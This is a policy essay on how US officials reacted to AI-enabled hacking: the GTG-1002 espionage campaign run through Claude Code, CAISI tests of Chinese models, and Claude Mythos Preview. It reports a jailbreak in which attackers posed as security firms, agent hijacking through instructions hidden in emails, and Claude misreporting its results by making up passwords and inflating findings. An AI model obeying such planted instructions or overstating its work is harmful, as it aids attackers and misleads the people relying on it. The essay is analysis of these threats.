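American officials feared Chinese hackers long before language models could carry out cyberattacks. In February 2024, CISA, the NSA and the FBI warned that a Chinese group known as Volt Typhoon had broken into the networks of American communications, energy, transport and water organizations, in some cases at least five years earlier. The agencies believed the group was preparing to disrupt those services in a conflict with the United States. Later that year, investigators found that another Chinese group, Salt Typhoon, had broken into American telecommunications companies, taken call records and listened to some conversations. By December, the White House had counted at least nine affected companies. The group's reported targets included the phones of Trump and Vance, who were then running for office. Nobody has shown that either campaign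 depended on AI. So when Anthropic announced in November 2025 that Chinese hackers had used its model, it was reporting that an adversary Washington already took seriously had a new tool.

### Anthropic's report on GTG-1002

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a spying operation the company noticed in mid-September of that year. The attackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for writing and running software, against roughly 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of break-ins. It attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it named GTG-1002. SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025) reports that the company had "high confidence" in that attribution.

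The attackers jailbroke Claude, meaning they got it to give help that its safeguards are meant to refuse, by claiming to work for legitimate security firms. Anthropic estimated that Claude then did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, from mapping networks to sorting stolen data. People chose the targets and approved the important steps, such as the move from reconnaissance to attack and the choice of which data to take. In one phase Anthropic described, Claude worked for one to four hours and its human operator for two to ten minutes.

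The 80 to 90% figure doesn't seem to count the work of building the software that directed Claude. Anthropic based the figure partly on Claude's speed, which peaked at several operations per second. But ordinary scanning software is fast too, so the speed shows that the attack was automated but reveals little about how much judgment Claude exercised. Anthropic also didn't say how many people took part or what the campaign cost, so it's hard to tell how many skilled hackers Claude replaced.

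Claude also often overstated its findings and sometimes made things up, claiming to have passwords that didn't work or presenting public information as an important discovery. The operators had to check its results, which Anthropic called an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Still, a spy agency can tolerate many false reports if checking them takes a few minutes and the break-in would otherwise take days.

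### Skeptics and the charge of lobbying

SC Media pointed out within a day that major disclosures of state espionage usually come with statements from victims, coordination with governments and analysis by independent researchers. According to heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*, the British security researcher Kevin Beaumont complained that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, which are traces, such as the addresses of an attacker's servers, that other defenders can look for in their own systems. CyberScoop reported that Beaumont also thought attackers could already do what Anthropic described. Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, doubted that the attackers had got the models to do things nobody else could. Daniel Card, another security researcher, called the disclosure "a marketing stunt".

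Others thought Anthropic wanted regulation. When Chris Murphy, a Democratic senator, responded to the news by demanding urgent AI regulation, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told him that people who wanted regulatory capture were manipulating him. LeCun thought they were using dubious studies to scare the public so that governments would regulate open-source models out of existence. Sacks had accused Anthropic of pursuing regulatory capture a month earlier. LeCun also had an interest in the matter, because Meta published models that anyone could download.

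Some of these objections are weaker than they first appear. Anthropic itself wrote that the attackers relied overwhelmingly on open-source tools. It claimed that Claude could coordinate those tools, which is compatible with Beaumont's point that they were old. Outside the company, researchers at New York University had already used a public version of ChatGPT to automate large parts of a ransomware attack, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment, as CyberScoop noted. And a company that only wanted publicity would probably not have dwelt on how attackers tricked their way past its safeguards and how its product produced false results. A company lobbying for regulation might have, so this point is a stronger reply to Card's charge than to LeCun's.

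The complaint about missing traces seems harder to dismiss, because Anthropic told the authorities and the affected organizations, but everyone else had to take its word. It published no evidence for the attribution to China, whose Foreign Ministry said that the country does not support hacking. Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack* found the same split among specialists over how autonomous the operation had been. By the summer of 2026, government testers had watched several models complete an entire simulated network attack, which weakens the general doubt about whether a model can link the steps together but doesn't confirm what happened in September 2025.

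The political response to GTG-1002 fits poorly with two of the five explanations, rivalry with China and demonstrated capability. Both would predict a quick change in policy, because the case had a Chinese state culprit, an American model and real victims. But the cyber strategy and legislative framework that the White House published four months later contained no check on models before release. Officials may have shared the skeptics' doubts. They may also have been reluctant to require the obvious remedy, which was for an American company to monitor its customers more closely, because the government opposed burdening AI developers.

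### CAISI's tests of Chinese models

CAISI started publishing evaluations of Chinese models six weeks before Anthropic's announcement. Most of these models are open-weight, meaning the developer publishes the trained parameters and anyone can download the model, run it privately and change it. A company that sells access to a model over the internet can block a suspicious customer, but a developer can't do this once the weights are public.

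The first evaluation, from September 30, 2025, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. CAISI tested them on 19 public and private benchmarks, or standard sets of tasks. The best American model solved over 20% more of the software engineering and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model.

CAISI also tested the models for agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material an agent will read, such as an email, to make the agent act against its user. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than agents built on American frontier models. In the simulation, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away passwords. With a common jailbreak, the same DeepSeek model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared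 with 8% for the American models.

These results describe a poor product more than a dangerous hacker. Lutnick presented them that way, announcing that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". South China Morning Post's *Tech war* (2025) highlighted the wording about "adversary AI", which matches the tasks Lutnick had given CAISI in June.

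The Chinese models got better at hacking in later evaluations. The percentages below come from different tests, so they can be compared within a row but not always between rows.

| Chinese model | Evaluation published | Cyber result | American models on the same test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking (Moonshot AI) | December 2025 | 40% on Cybench | GPT-5: 74%; Opus 4: 47% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | 32% on CTF-Archive-Diamond, estimated from part of the test | GPT-5.5: 71%; Opus 4.6: 46% |
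| GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | July 2026 | 21% on ExploitBench | Mythos Preview: 57%; GPT-5.5: 41% |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | July 2026 | Step 17 of 32 in a simulated network attack, on average | Most capable US models: step 28.5 |

Cybench and CTF-Archive-Diamond are sets of puzzles in which the model must break a small system to get a hidden piece of text. ExploitBench gives the model 41 known flaws in the software that runs web programs in Google's Chrome browser and measures how powerful an exploit the model can build from each. Because the flaws are provided, ExploitBench doesn't test whether the model can find them.

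Kimi K2 Thinking did no better on Cybench than DeepSeek V3.1, a model from the first evaluation. It did worse than gpt-oss, an American open-weight model that scored about 50%. CAISI (2025) called Kimi K2 Thinking's overall improvement modest.

CAISI (2026) estimated how far DeepSeek V4 Pro trails American models, using a method from educational testing. The method treats models as students and tasks as exam questions, and gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ. The chance that a model solves a task is σ(θ − δ), where σ is an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1, so a model whose ability equals the difficulty succeeds half the time. CAISI estimates these values from all the results and then looks for American models with similar ability. V4 Pro's ability was close to that of GPT-5, which was about eight months old. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek had chosen for its own report,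 V4 Pro looked only about two months behind. CAISI had committed to its tests in advance, which is a good reason to prefer its figure, but the difference shows how much the estimated lag depends on the choice of tests.

The gap in hacking was smaller by the summer. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model, released in June, had similar cyber skills to Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model released in February. The AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government's testing body, put GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind the frontier in hacking. AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

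None of the publicly available hijacking attacks that CAISI tried on GLM-5.2 worked, which also made it harder to say that Chinese models in general were easy to hijack. The model refused most openly malicious requests, but it refused none of the ten exploit-writing tasks that CAISI gave it without stating a malicious purpose. Testing refusals has limited value, since someone who downloads an open-weight model can remove its refusals altogether.

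Two weeks later, the American and British institutes published their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They tested K3 on a simulated company network of about 20 machines, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours to attack. K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best American models completed it in six and seven. On ExploitBench, K3 never reached the most serious result, in which the attacker can run any code on the target. The leading American models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

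Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, came closer still. In August the company said it would hold back the model's weights for two weeks while it strengthened its controls, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reported that NIST estimated the model was around four months behind leading American systems. According to the same article, Anthropic rated GLM-5.3 almost level with Mythos, with working attacks in 12% of attempts compared with 14% for Mythos. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has argued for restrictions on China, so NIST's more cautious estimate deserves more weight.

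### What the tests leave open

The simulated network in the K3 test was easier to attack than a well-run real one. It had no defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms and a path that its designers had deliberately left open, and the model started with access to the network. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended business systems on its own if someone directed it to and gave it initial access. That finding is serious for the hypothetical water utility but much less so for a large bank whose staff watch its network at night.

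Comparisons with American models also need care, because the testers switched off the developers' safeguards to measure the most those models could do. Their scores therefore include help that an ordinary customer would not get. In the safeguard tests of GLM-5.2, CAISI left the American protections on and added none to the Chinese models, because someone running them privately would use them that way. Both choices are sensible, but they mean that the Chinese models' skill scores are closer than the American models' to what a criminal would actually get.

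Benchmarks can't show who will use a model or what it might do under conditions the testers haven't thought of. CAISI's mandate includes looking for backdoors, but these evaluations don't list one among their main findings. A Chinese developer's model could contain a hidden behavior that ordinary tests miss, as the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on the Chinese Communist Party warned in a joint November 2026 report. A search that finds no backdoor neither confirms nor rules out such behavior.

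American officials and legislators drew much the same conclusion, that Americans should use American AI, from opposite test results. In September 2025, officials said Chinese models were so weak that Americans should avoid them. By November 2026, the House committees were warning that Chinese models were so strong, particularly at hacking, that the US could no longer assume it had a safe six-month lead. These positions are compatible, since a model can be insecure for its users and still be useful to attackers. But if weak and strong results both lead to the same conclusion, it must rest partly on something other than the results.

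### A reason to act and a reason to hurry

Officials have used China both to justify acting on AI-enabled hacking and to argue against slowing American companies down. In January 2025, Sacks wrote that DeepSeek's success showed Trump had been right to revoke Biden's AI order. He said the order had held American companies back without regard for whether China would do the same. Eight months later, Lutnick presented DeepSeek's models as a danger that a government testing center needed to expose. Vance argued against delay in a May 2025 interview with The New York Times, asking what would happen if the United States paused and China didn't.

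The NSA, CISA and FBI made the fullest security version of the argument in September 2026. Their *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of copying American models on a huge scale. Distillation, or training one model on the outputs of another, is a normal technique, but the agencies said these companies had used proxies and other disguises to get around American restrictions, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They also warned that better Chinese models could strengthen cyberattacks against the United States and its allies, according to The Tribune's *US NSA and other agencies warn China AI firms copying capabilities*.

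In a press release reported in MeriTalk's *CISA, NSA, FBI Warn Chinese AI Firms Are Targeting US Models*, CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, urged American companies to protect themselves against campaigns that "threaten to close the gap". He also spoke of "fostering the innovation crucial to America's global competitiveness". So he used the Chinese threat to ask companies for more security while assuring them that nobody wanted to slow them down. The agencies' voluntary and fairly modest advice was to watch for suspicious accounts, make answers less useful to suspected copiers, and share information.

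The House committees also combined the arguments. Their chairmen compared Chinese models to the cheap Huawei and ZTE equipment that small American phone companies bought, which Congress later had to fund a $5 billion program to replace. They warned that a model is harder to remove than network equipment because people can rename it and build it into other products. But the first group of recommendations in the House Homeland Security Committee's report is about building an American alternative, which means more American open-weight models that criminals could also download.

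The drawbacks of delaying an American model depend on how far behind Chinese models are. Suppose an American company finishes a model that is unusually good at hacking, and a Chinese company will publish the weights of an equally good one four months later. Holding the American model back gives software makers four months to find and repair flaws before anyone can download such a tool. Google could fix many flaws in Chrome in that time, though a water utility would probably still be using the same remote-access tool. Meanwhile, the American company loses four months of sales, and the Chinese model arrives anyway. An official worried about hacking would see the delay as a short but valuable head start, while one more worried about the race with China would see a sacrifice that barely changes the outcome.

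If Chinese companies learn their best techniques by distilling American models, as the three agencies believe, then releasing a powerful model widely helps them catch up, and withholding it slows them down too. Restraint would then help China less than Vance feared. There is little evidence, however, that Chinese models gained their hacking skill in particular this way. Researchers at the security company Graphistry suspected that GLM-5.2 might be a distillation of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). Z.ai did not respond to a request for comment.

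Vance's question also assumed that China would show no restraint. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that in the autumn of 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce proposed banning exports of AI tools that could attack critical infrastructure, government networks or military targets. Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot released models with weaker offensive abilities, and Alibaba kept the weights of its newest flagship private. Beijing may have cared more about keeping a strategic asset at home than about protecting anyone else. Either way, the claim that China would be reckless while the United States was cautious had become less convincing by the time the two governments agreed to hold talks on AI.

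Rivalry with China alone also can't explain why the government acted when it did. Trump postponed signing his order on frontier models in May 2026 and signed it in June, but the rivalry was just as strong in both months.

### Criminals with American models

Criminals can misuse American models without China's help. A few months before it disclosed GTG-1002, Anthropic reported that a criminal had used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organizations and demand money to keep it private. Anthropic didn't present this as Chinese espionage, and people directed the attacks much more closely than in the GTG-1002 campaign. After GTG-1002, Anthropic predicted that less experienced and poorly funded groups would be able to carry out large attacks of the same kind.

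The China argument can extend to some crimes because the tool is Chinese, whoever uses it. Ding and Anderson reported that, according to researchers at the security company CrowdStrike, hackers had used a DeepSeek model against organizations in 14 countries. The House chairmen cited a series of break-ins at South Korean banks and other financial institutions as an early warning, since the attacker had reportedly used a Chinese-made hacking tool with a DeepSeek model. If a criminal in Ohio uses a DeepSeek model to steal from a hospital in Texas, an official can describe the attack as part of a problem with China.

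That doesn't work when the same criminal uses Claude or ChatGPT. The best defense of the China explanation is the AI Action Plan's argument that American models show what adversaries will soon have. This is more plausible than it was in 2025 because the gap between American and Chinese models is shrinking. The argument justifies studying American models, but it offers little reason to keep them away from American criminals or to improve their safeguards, which have no effect on Chinese models.

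The threat from China explains the government's public emphasis better than it explains why the government is concerned about AI-enabled hacking. Each CAISI evaluation described here names a Chinese model in its title, although American models were better at hacking in every one. Part of the reason may be that CAISI relies on voluntary agreements with American developers, who would not welcome similar reports about their own products. The June 2026 order is harder to fit into this pattern, because its threshold depends on what a model can do, regardless of who uses it.

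## Claude Mythos Preview and the White House

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026. The announcement described no attack carried out with the model and mentioned state-sponsored hackers from China and other countries only as part of the general threat. Yet within a month, officials who had opposed AI rules were discussing whether to review new models before companies released them. By May 21 they had an order ready for Trump to sign, but he postponed it that day, saying it might get in the way of America's lead over China.

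### What Anthropic claimed

In *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic claimed that the model had found thousands of zero-days in a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It gave examples that the software's makers had since fixed. A 27-year-old flaw in the OpenBSD operating system let an attacker crash a machine by connecting to it. Several flaws in Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, let an ordinary user take complete control of a machine. Automated testing tools had run a faulty line in FFmpeg, a video program, five million times without detecting the flaw. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (2026), the Anthropic researchers Carlini, Cheng and colleagues thought the FFmpeg flaw would be hard to turn into a working exploit.

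The same researchers tested how well the model could turn flaws in Firefox into exploits. Its predecessor, Opus 4.6, had succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked it to find a serious vulnerability overnight and had a complete exploit by morning. The company said it hadn't trained the model specifically for this and attributed the ability to general improvements in coding and reasoning. If so, any developer whose models got better at programming could expect the same result.

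Outsiders could check little of this in April. Over 99% of the flaws were still unfixed, so Anthropic withheld the details. Contractors for Anthropic reviewed 198 of the model's reports by hand and gave the flaw exactly the same severity rating as the model in 89% of them. But Anthropic had sent them the flaws that looked most serious, so the figure may not hold for the rest. For some of the secret flaws, Anthropic published a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a document about the flaw. The code alone doesn't show that the flaw is real, but once Anthropic releases the document, anyone can confirm that it matches the code and therefore existed in April.

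Anthropic did not offer the model for general sale. Through an arrangement it called Project Glasswing, it gave access to 11 named partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain important software. They would get up to $100 million of free use to find and repair flaws before other AI developers had equally capable models. Anthropic hoped to sell models of the same class once it had safeguards that could block their most dangerous output.

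### The British test

AISI, the British testing body, published independent results in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on AISI's expert-level puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025. Each puzzle tests only a few skills, so AISI had also built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. Taking over the network requires 32 steps, beginning with reconnaissance, and AISI estimates that people would need 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model.

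The model succeeded in three of ten attempts, and an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had a 30% chance of success and the attempts were independent, five of them would give about an 83% chance of at least one success. Attempts against a real company would not be independent, because a failed one might set off an alarm and lead someone to close the gap. The test network, like the one in the Kimi K3 test, had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended business systems once someone had given it access.

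Mythos Preview did not finish AISI's other simulation, Cooling Tower, which involves operational technology (the computers that control physical equipment). It got stuck in the simulation's ordinary IT systems, so the failure reveals little about how well it can attack the equipment. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), AISI later found that the stronger version that Anthropic's partners had received finished Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts.

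Epoch AI, a research institute, combined about 15 cyber benchmarks and found Mythos Preview roughly seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of three to 13 months. Most of these benchmarks measure how well a model builds exploits. The evidence that Mythos Preview was much better at finding flaws was weaker. Serious vulnerabilities from 21 notable organizations exceeded their 2025 level by 142% in April and 262% in May, but Anthropic was paying for an enormous search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same money. In curl, a heavily audited code library, Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms.

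As models get better at finding unknown flaws, software makers can use them to find and fix flaws in their own products. But models that are better at building exploits put everyone who hasn't installed last year's updates in more danger, including small organizations like the hypothetical water utility with its old remote-access tool, because those flaws are already public and an attacker only has to use them.

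### The banks

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called the heads of several of the largest American banks to the Treasury on Tuesday, April 7, the day of Anthropic's announcement. Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026) and the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell both give that date. GZERO Media's *Could Mythos prompt Trump admin U-turn on AI regulation?* puts the meeting three days later, perhaps because the news came out only on April 9.

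The chief executives of Citigroup, Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Goldman Sachs attended the meeting. Most were already in Washington for other meetings. Bessent and Powell wanted to make sure the executives knew about the risks from Mythos and similar models and were protecting their systems. Some of Bloomberg's sources took Powell's presence as a sign that the concern was about the whole financial system, not the administration's quarrel with Anthropic.

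The meeting supports the agency-fit explanation, even though neither the NSA nor CISA convened it. Regulators already required banks to hold some capital against losses from cyberattacks, and the Fed had examiners who knew how banks worked. Bessent and Powell could treat Mythos as a new source of a familiar risk, without needing a new law or an opinion about where AI was heading.

They also acted before AISI had published its test. Anthropic had briefed senior officials before the release, according to a source in Reuters' *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026), so the first federal response probably relied heavily on Anthropic's account of its own product. Anthropic's report five months earlier that Chinese hackers had used Claude had led to no comparable response. One difference may be that Anthropic was now giving up sales, at least for a while,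 and giving the model to companies that could contradict its claims, including Google, which makes competing models.

On April 10, Hassett told Fox News that Anthropic had agreed to hold back the model's public release until officials had "figured everything out". But Anthropic had described the restriction as its own decision. GZERO Media points out that, either way, the company had no obligation to hold the model back.

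### Small towns

On a call with the heads of the biggest AI companies, Vance said that models like Mythos could disrupt small-town banks, hospitals and water plants through attacks that local governments weren't equipped to handle. *How Anthropic's Mythos threw the White House AI strategy into chaos* (Ramkumar, Schwartz and Andrews, The Wall Street Journal, 2026) describes the call. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, joined the call, as did Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI, the heads of Google and Microsoft, Bessent, Rubio, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. A White House briefing on the newest models had contributed to Vance's alarm.

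The date of the call is uncertain. Ramkumar and colleagues put it in April. Varghese (2026), in *Vance, Bessent questioned tech giants on AI security before Anthropic's Mythos release*, relays a CNBC report of a call a week before the release, which would be around the end of March. TheWrap's *JD Vance Holds AI Wake-Up Call With Tech CEOs* places it after the release, in the same week as a report that unauthorized users had accessed Mythos. CNBC's list of participants included the heads of two security companies but not Musk, so there may have been two calls. If either took place before April 7, the White House was worried before the public had heard Anthropic's claims.

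In Paris, Vance had defended small companies against regulators. He was now trying to protect small towns from hackers, which didn't require him to take back anything he had said about AI safety. Voters in every state depend on hospitals and water plants, and they can understand why attacks on these facilities would be bad without a theory about machine intelligence.

The test results gave his fear some support, since AISI thought Mythos could attack small and weakly defended systems. Project Glasswing helped these systems less directly, because its named partners were mostly large technology companies that could repair their own products, and a water plant benefits from a repair only after someone installs it. OpenAI and Anthropic also briefed House Homeland Security Committee staff in April. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026) mentions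 the threat to infrastructure operators that lack resources, so the worry about small operators had reached Congress too.

### The Pentagon's fight with Anthropic

While Bessent was warning banks about Anthropic's model, the Pentagon was in court defending its decision to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label it usually gives only to foreign adversaries. The Defense Department had demanded that the company make Claude available for "all lawful purposes", but Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass domestic surveillance or for developing autonomous weapons. After the talks failed, the department applied the label and moved to make its own suppliers drop Anthropic too. Trump said every federal agency must stop using the company's products.

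A federal court in California had paused the label on Anthropic, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. But in the week of the Mythos announcement, a federal appeals court declined for the time being to pause the Pentagon's designation.

White House chief of staff Susie Wiles and Bessent met Amodei on April 17. Axios' *Bessent and Wiles met Anthropic's Amodei in sign of thaw* (2026) reports that both sides tried to keep the Pentagon dispute separate from Anthropic's dealings with other departments, several of which wanted Mythos. When reporters asked Trump about the meeting, he replied "I have no idea", according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Meeting Was Productive, White House Says* (2026).

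The White House said afterward that the conversation had explored the balance between advancing innovation and "ensuring safety". Ten months earlier, Lutnick had dismissed AI safety as a matter of opinion. If officials accepted hacking as a risk because it let them avoid the safety debate, one would expect them to avoid the word "safety" too, but they avoided it less consistently once they needed something from Anthropic.

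Two days after the meeting, Axios reported that the NSA was already using the model, although the agency is part of the Defense Department (*NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist*, 2026). Reuters could not immediately confirm this (*National Security Agency is using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist, Axios reports*, 2026). The New York Times later reported that the agency was using Mythos to assess vulnerabilities in American government software, according to The Decoder's *White House briefed Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI on plans*. GZERO Media reported that CISA still had no access to Mythos, even though CISA defends civilian agencies.

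Some of the best evidence that the state wanted the hacking capability for itself is that the NSA had Mythos before the main civilian cyber defense agency did, and that the Pentagon had punished Anthropic for setting conditions on military use. But the Pentagon did so before Anthropic announced Mythos, in a dispute about surveillance and weapons, so that dispute can't explain why officials began to want safeguards against hacking. Looking for flaws in government software is also defensive work, and none of these reports establishes that the NSA used Mythos to break into foreign systems.

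Mythos improved Anthropic's position in Washington. Axios' *White House workshops plan to bring back Anthropic* (2026) reported that by April 29 the White House was drafting guidance to let agencies get around the label and use the company's new models. An unnamed official had complained that Anthropic was using "this Mythos cyber weapon to find friendly ears in the government", and succeeding. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, defended the label but called Mythos a "separate national security moment", according to Futurism's *Myth or Mythos*. The confusion lasted for months. In August, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described how defense contractors told to purge Anthropic's products had learned within a month that they could ignore those instructions for now.

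The administration also asked Anthropic to wait before giving Mythos to more companies and operators of critical infrastructure, Ramkumar and colleagues reported. The request was odd given officials' fears for water plants, because it delayed a tool that could have helped such operators or their suppliers. Officials may have thought that each new user made a leak more likely. The worry had some basis, since unauthorized users had reportedly gained access through an outside vendor. On June 2 Anthropic announced about 150 more participants, after what *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) describes as several weeks of close collaboration with the government and others.

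### Bessent and Cairncross

The White House put Cairncross in charge of its response to Mythos, but Bessent thought he was too slow. *Scott Bessent has been raising the alarm on AI policy* (Cai, Sakellariadis and colleagues, 2026) reports that Bessent worried about infrastructure and the financial system, and that the two men disagreed about their responsibilities. Other officials were frustrated with Cairncross because they wanted more say over who got Mythos and how the government responded. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* reports that Cairncross thought the Treasury had become too involved, but also quotes a White House spokesperson saying the two were working closely together. Most of the other accounts come from unnamed people, who may have favored one side.

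In early May, Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* described a split between economic and technology advisers, who feared delays to AI products, and security officials, who feared a major cyberattack. Bessent doesn't fit that division, because he ran the Treasury but was pushing a security official to move faster. A plausible reason is that a successful attack on a large bank could start a financial crisis that he would have to manage.

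The dispute shows a limit to how much agency fit can explain. Hacking was familiar to so many parts of the government that several could claim responsibility for it. The Treasury dealt with the banks, Cairncross coordinated cyber policy, the NSA had technical expertise, and CAISI had agreements with AI developers. Because these bodies already existed, officials could start work on Mythos immediately, but they then had to decide who was in charge.

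### From formal review to a voluntary framework

Cairncross's office had been discussing a framework under which the Pentagon would lead safety tests of AI models for federal, state and local governments. One of Axios' sources said the framework was in the works before Mythos was released, so the model's demonstrated capability can't account for all of the new policy, though it probably explains the rush.

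On May 4 The New York Times reported a much broader idea, under which Trump might create a working group of executives and officials to design oversight of new models, possibly including a formal government review before release. The planners reportedly looked to Britain, where several agencies assess AI systems. Some officials wanted the government to see new models first but have no power to block them. The White House had already briefed Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on its plans. *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand*, in Axios, reported that sources at leading AI companies said they were cooperating to avoid "more draconian steps".

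| When reported | Proposal | Could the government stop a public release? |
|---|---|---|
| Early May, but begun before Mythos | Pentagon-led tests of models for government use | No, though a bad result might keep a model out of government |
| May 4 | Formal review before release | Possibly, depending on the design |
| May 4 | First access for the government | No |
| May 6 | A process like drug approval | Yes, if officials copied it closely |
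| May 21 | A voluntary framework for viewing models early | No |

Hassett made his comparison with drug approval on May 6, and allies of the administration attacked it. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a nonprofit that opposes excessive government intervention in business, said the FDA approach would upend Trump's pro-growth AI policy. The same day, Wiles wrote on X that the White House would empower "America's great innovators, not bureaucracy" to deploy powerful technologies safely. Her post made a compulsory review look unlikely, but it didn't rule out a review altogether.

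Before the planned signing, people who knew the draft order told reporters that it would direct security and civilian agencies to use AI models to strengthen federal networks and would create the voluntary framework, according to Nextgov's *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026). Trump was due to sign it on the afternoon of May 21, but the White House called off the ceremony. Cai and colleagues wrote that the order had been delayed before.

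Trump said he "didn't like certain aspects" of the order. He told reporters that the United States was leading China and everybody else, and that he didn't want to do "anything that's going to get in the way of that lead". He also talked about jobs and said he thought the order "could have been a blocker". Some of Nextgov's sources gave a different reason, that several technology executives couldn't attend the ceremony. That might explain a change of date, but not Trump's criticism of the order.

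His objection doesn't fit the draft very well, because a voluntary framework can't block a company that declines to take part. Perhaps he thought companies would feel unable to refuse, or that officials would later make the process compulsory, which Hassett had made more plausible.

The postponement is poor evidence that rivalry with China made the hacking risk acceptable, because the president cited that rivalry as his reason for not signing the government's main response to AI-enabled hacking.

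### Other causes

Changes in personnel may have made new rules easier to introduce. Sacks, who had led the deregulation of AI, left his post in March, and Wiles and Bessent took over AI policy. Sacks later said on his podcast that people were treating Mythos "like some existential threat", and that he didn't think it was one as long as everyone used AI tools to improve their security. So even he accepted that hacking was a problem. His departure can't explain why officials chose hacking over some other danger.

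Public unease is another possible explanation. A Pew survey found that 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. GZERO Media mentions fears about jobs and about data centers raising energy prices, but neither would lead a government to test models for hacking ability. Fear of the political fallout from a cyberattack fits better. The Decoder, citing the Times, reports that White House officials worried about this fallout if an AI-enabled attack caused serious damage. The developer had warned them in person, so they would have had trouble explaining why they had ignored the risk.

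There is little evidence that the banks lobbied. In the published accounts, Bessent summoned the banks, and nobody reports that they had asked him to act. Banks had also sometimes been unhappy with the capital rules for cyberattacks and other operational risks, so they had a reason not to exaggerate the danger. Fortune (2026) reported that in early May JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, called cyber "our biggest risk" but quickly turned to solutions and to how well the industry had prepared. The banks could still gain from a restricted release, because JPMorganChase was a launch partner and several others later got access.

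Anthropic had more to gain than the banks. It wanted the Pentagon's label removed, and it had lobbied for federal AI rules more than other AI companies had. It had also given money to a political group that Brad Carson co-leads. Carson, the advocate who had welcomed CAISI's new name, called the administration's change of attitude "a promising step in the right direction". These interests are a good reason to give the test by Britain's AISI more weight than Anthropic's announcement, but they don't make the company's claims about Mythos false, and AISI's results supported some of them.

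### Was it an overreaction?

Some administration officials and congressional aides thought the government was overreacting, according to Ramkumar and colleagues. Juan Londono of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, made the same argument in *If the administration panics at every AI advance*, published in the Washington Examiner on May 29, 2026. He accepted that the new models could help even an amateur criminal launch a large attack, but objected that the government had abandoned a light-touch policy merely because the technology had improved. He argued that AI will keep improving, so a government that reacts this way each time will end up with ever harsher rules and no real policy.

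Londono's main precedent was the internet. Thirty years ago, he wrote, no regulator foresaw online shopping on its present scale or the many small businesses that now depend on the web, and strict early rules might have prevented them. He also thought the government already had the tools it needed, since CAISI had voluntary agreements to test most leading developers' models before launch.

GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, matched Mythos on several cyber benchmarks and its release caused no catastrophe, but this does little to show that the alarm about Mythos was unwarranted. Epoch AI found that some of these comparisons used an early version of Mythos Preview, and that others used tests too easy to separate the two models. OpenAI had also limited access to its most capable cyber model. A few weeks without a catastrophe are weak evidence because a stolen exploit-building tool might do its damage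 later. Epoch AI concluded that if capabilities like those of Mythos became widely available, organizations would have to fix flaws much faster to prevent a big increase in successful attacks.

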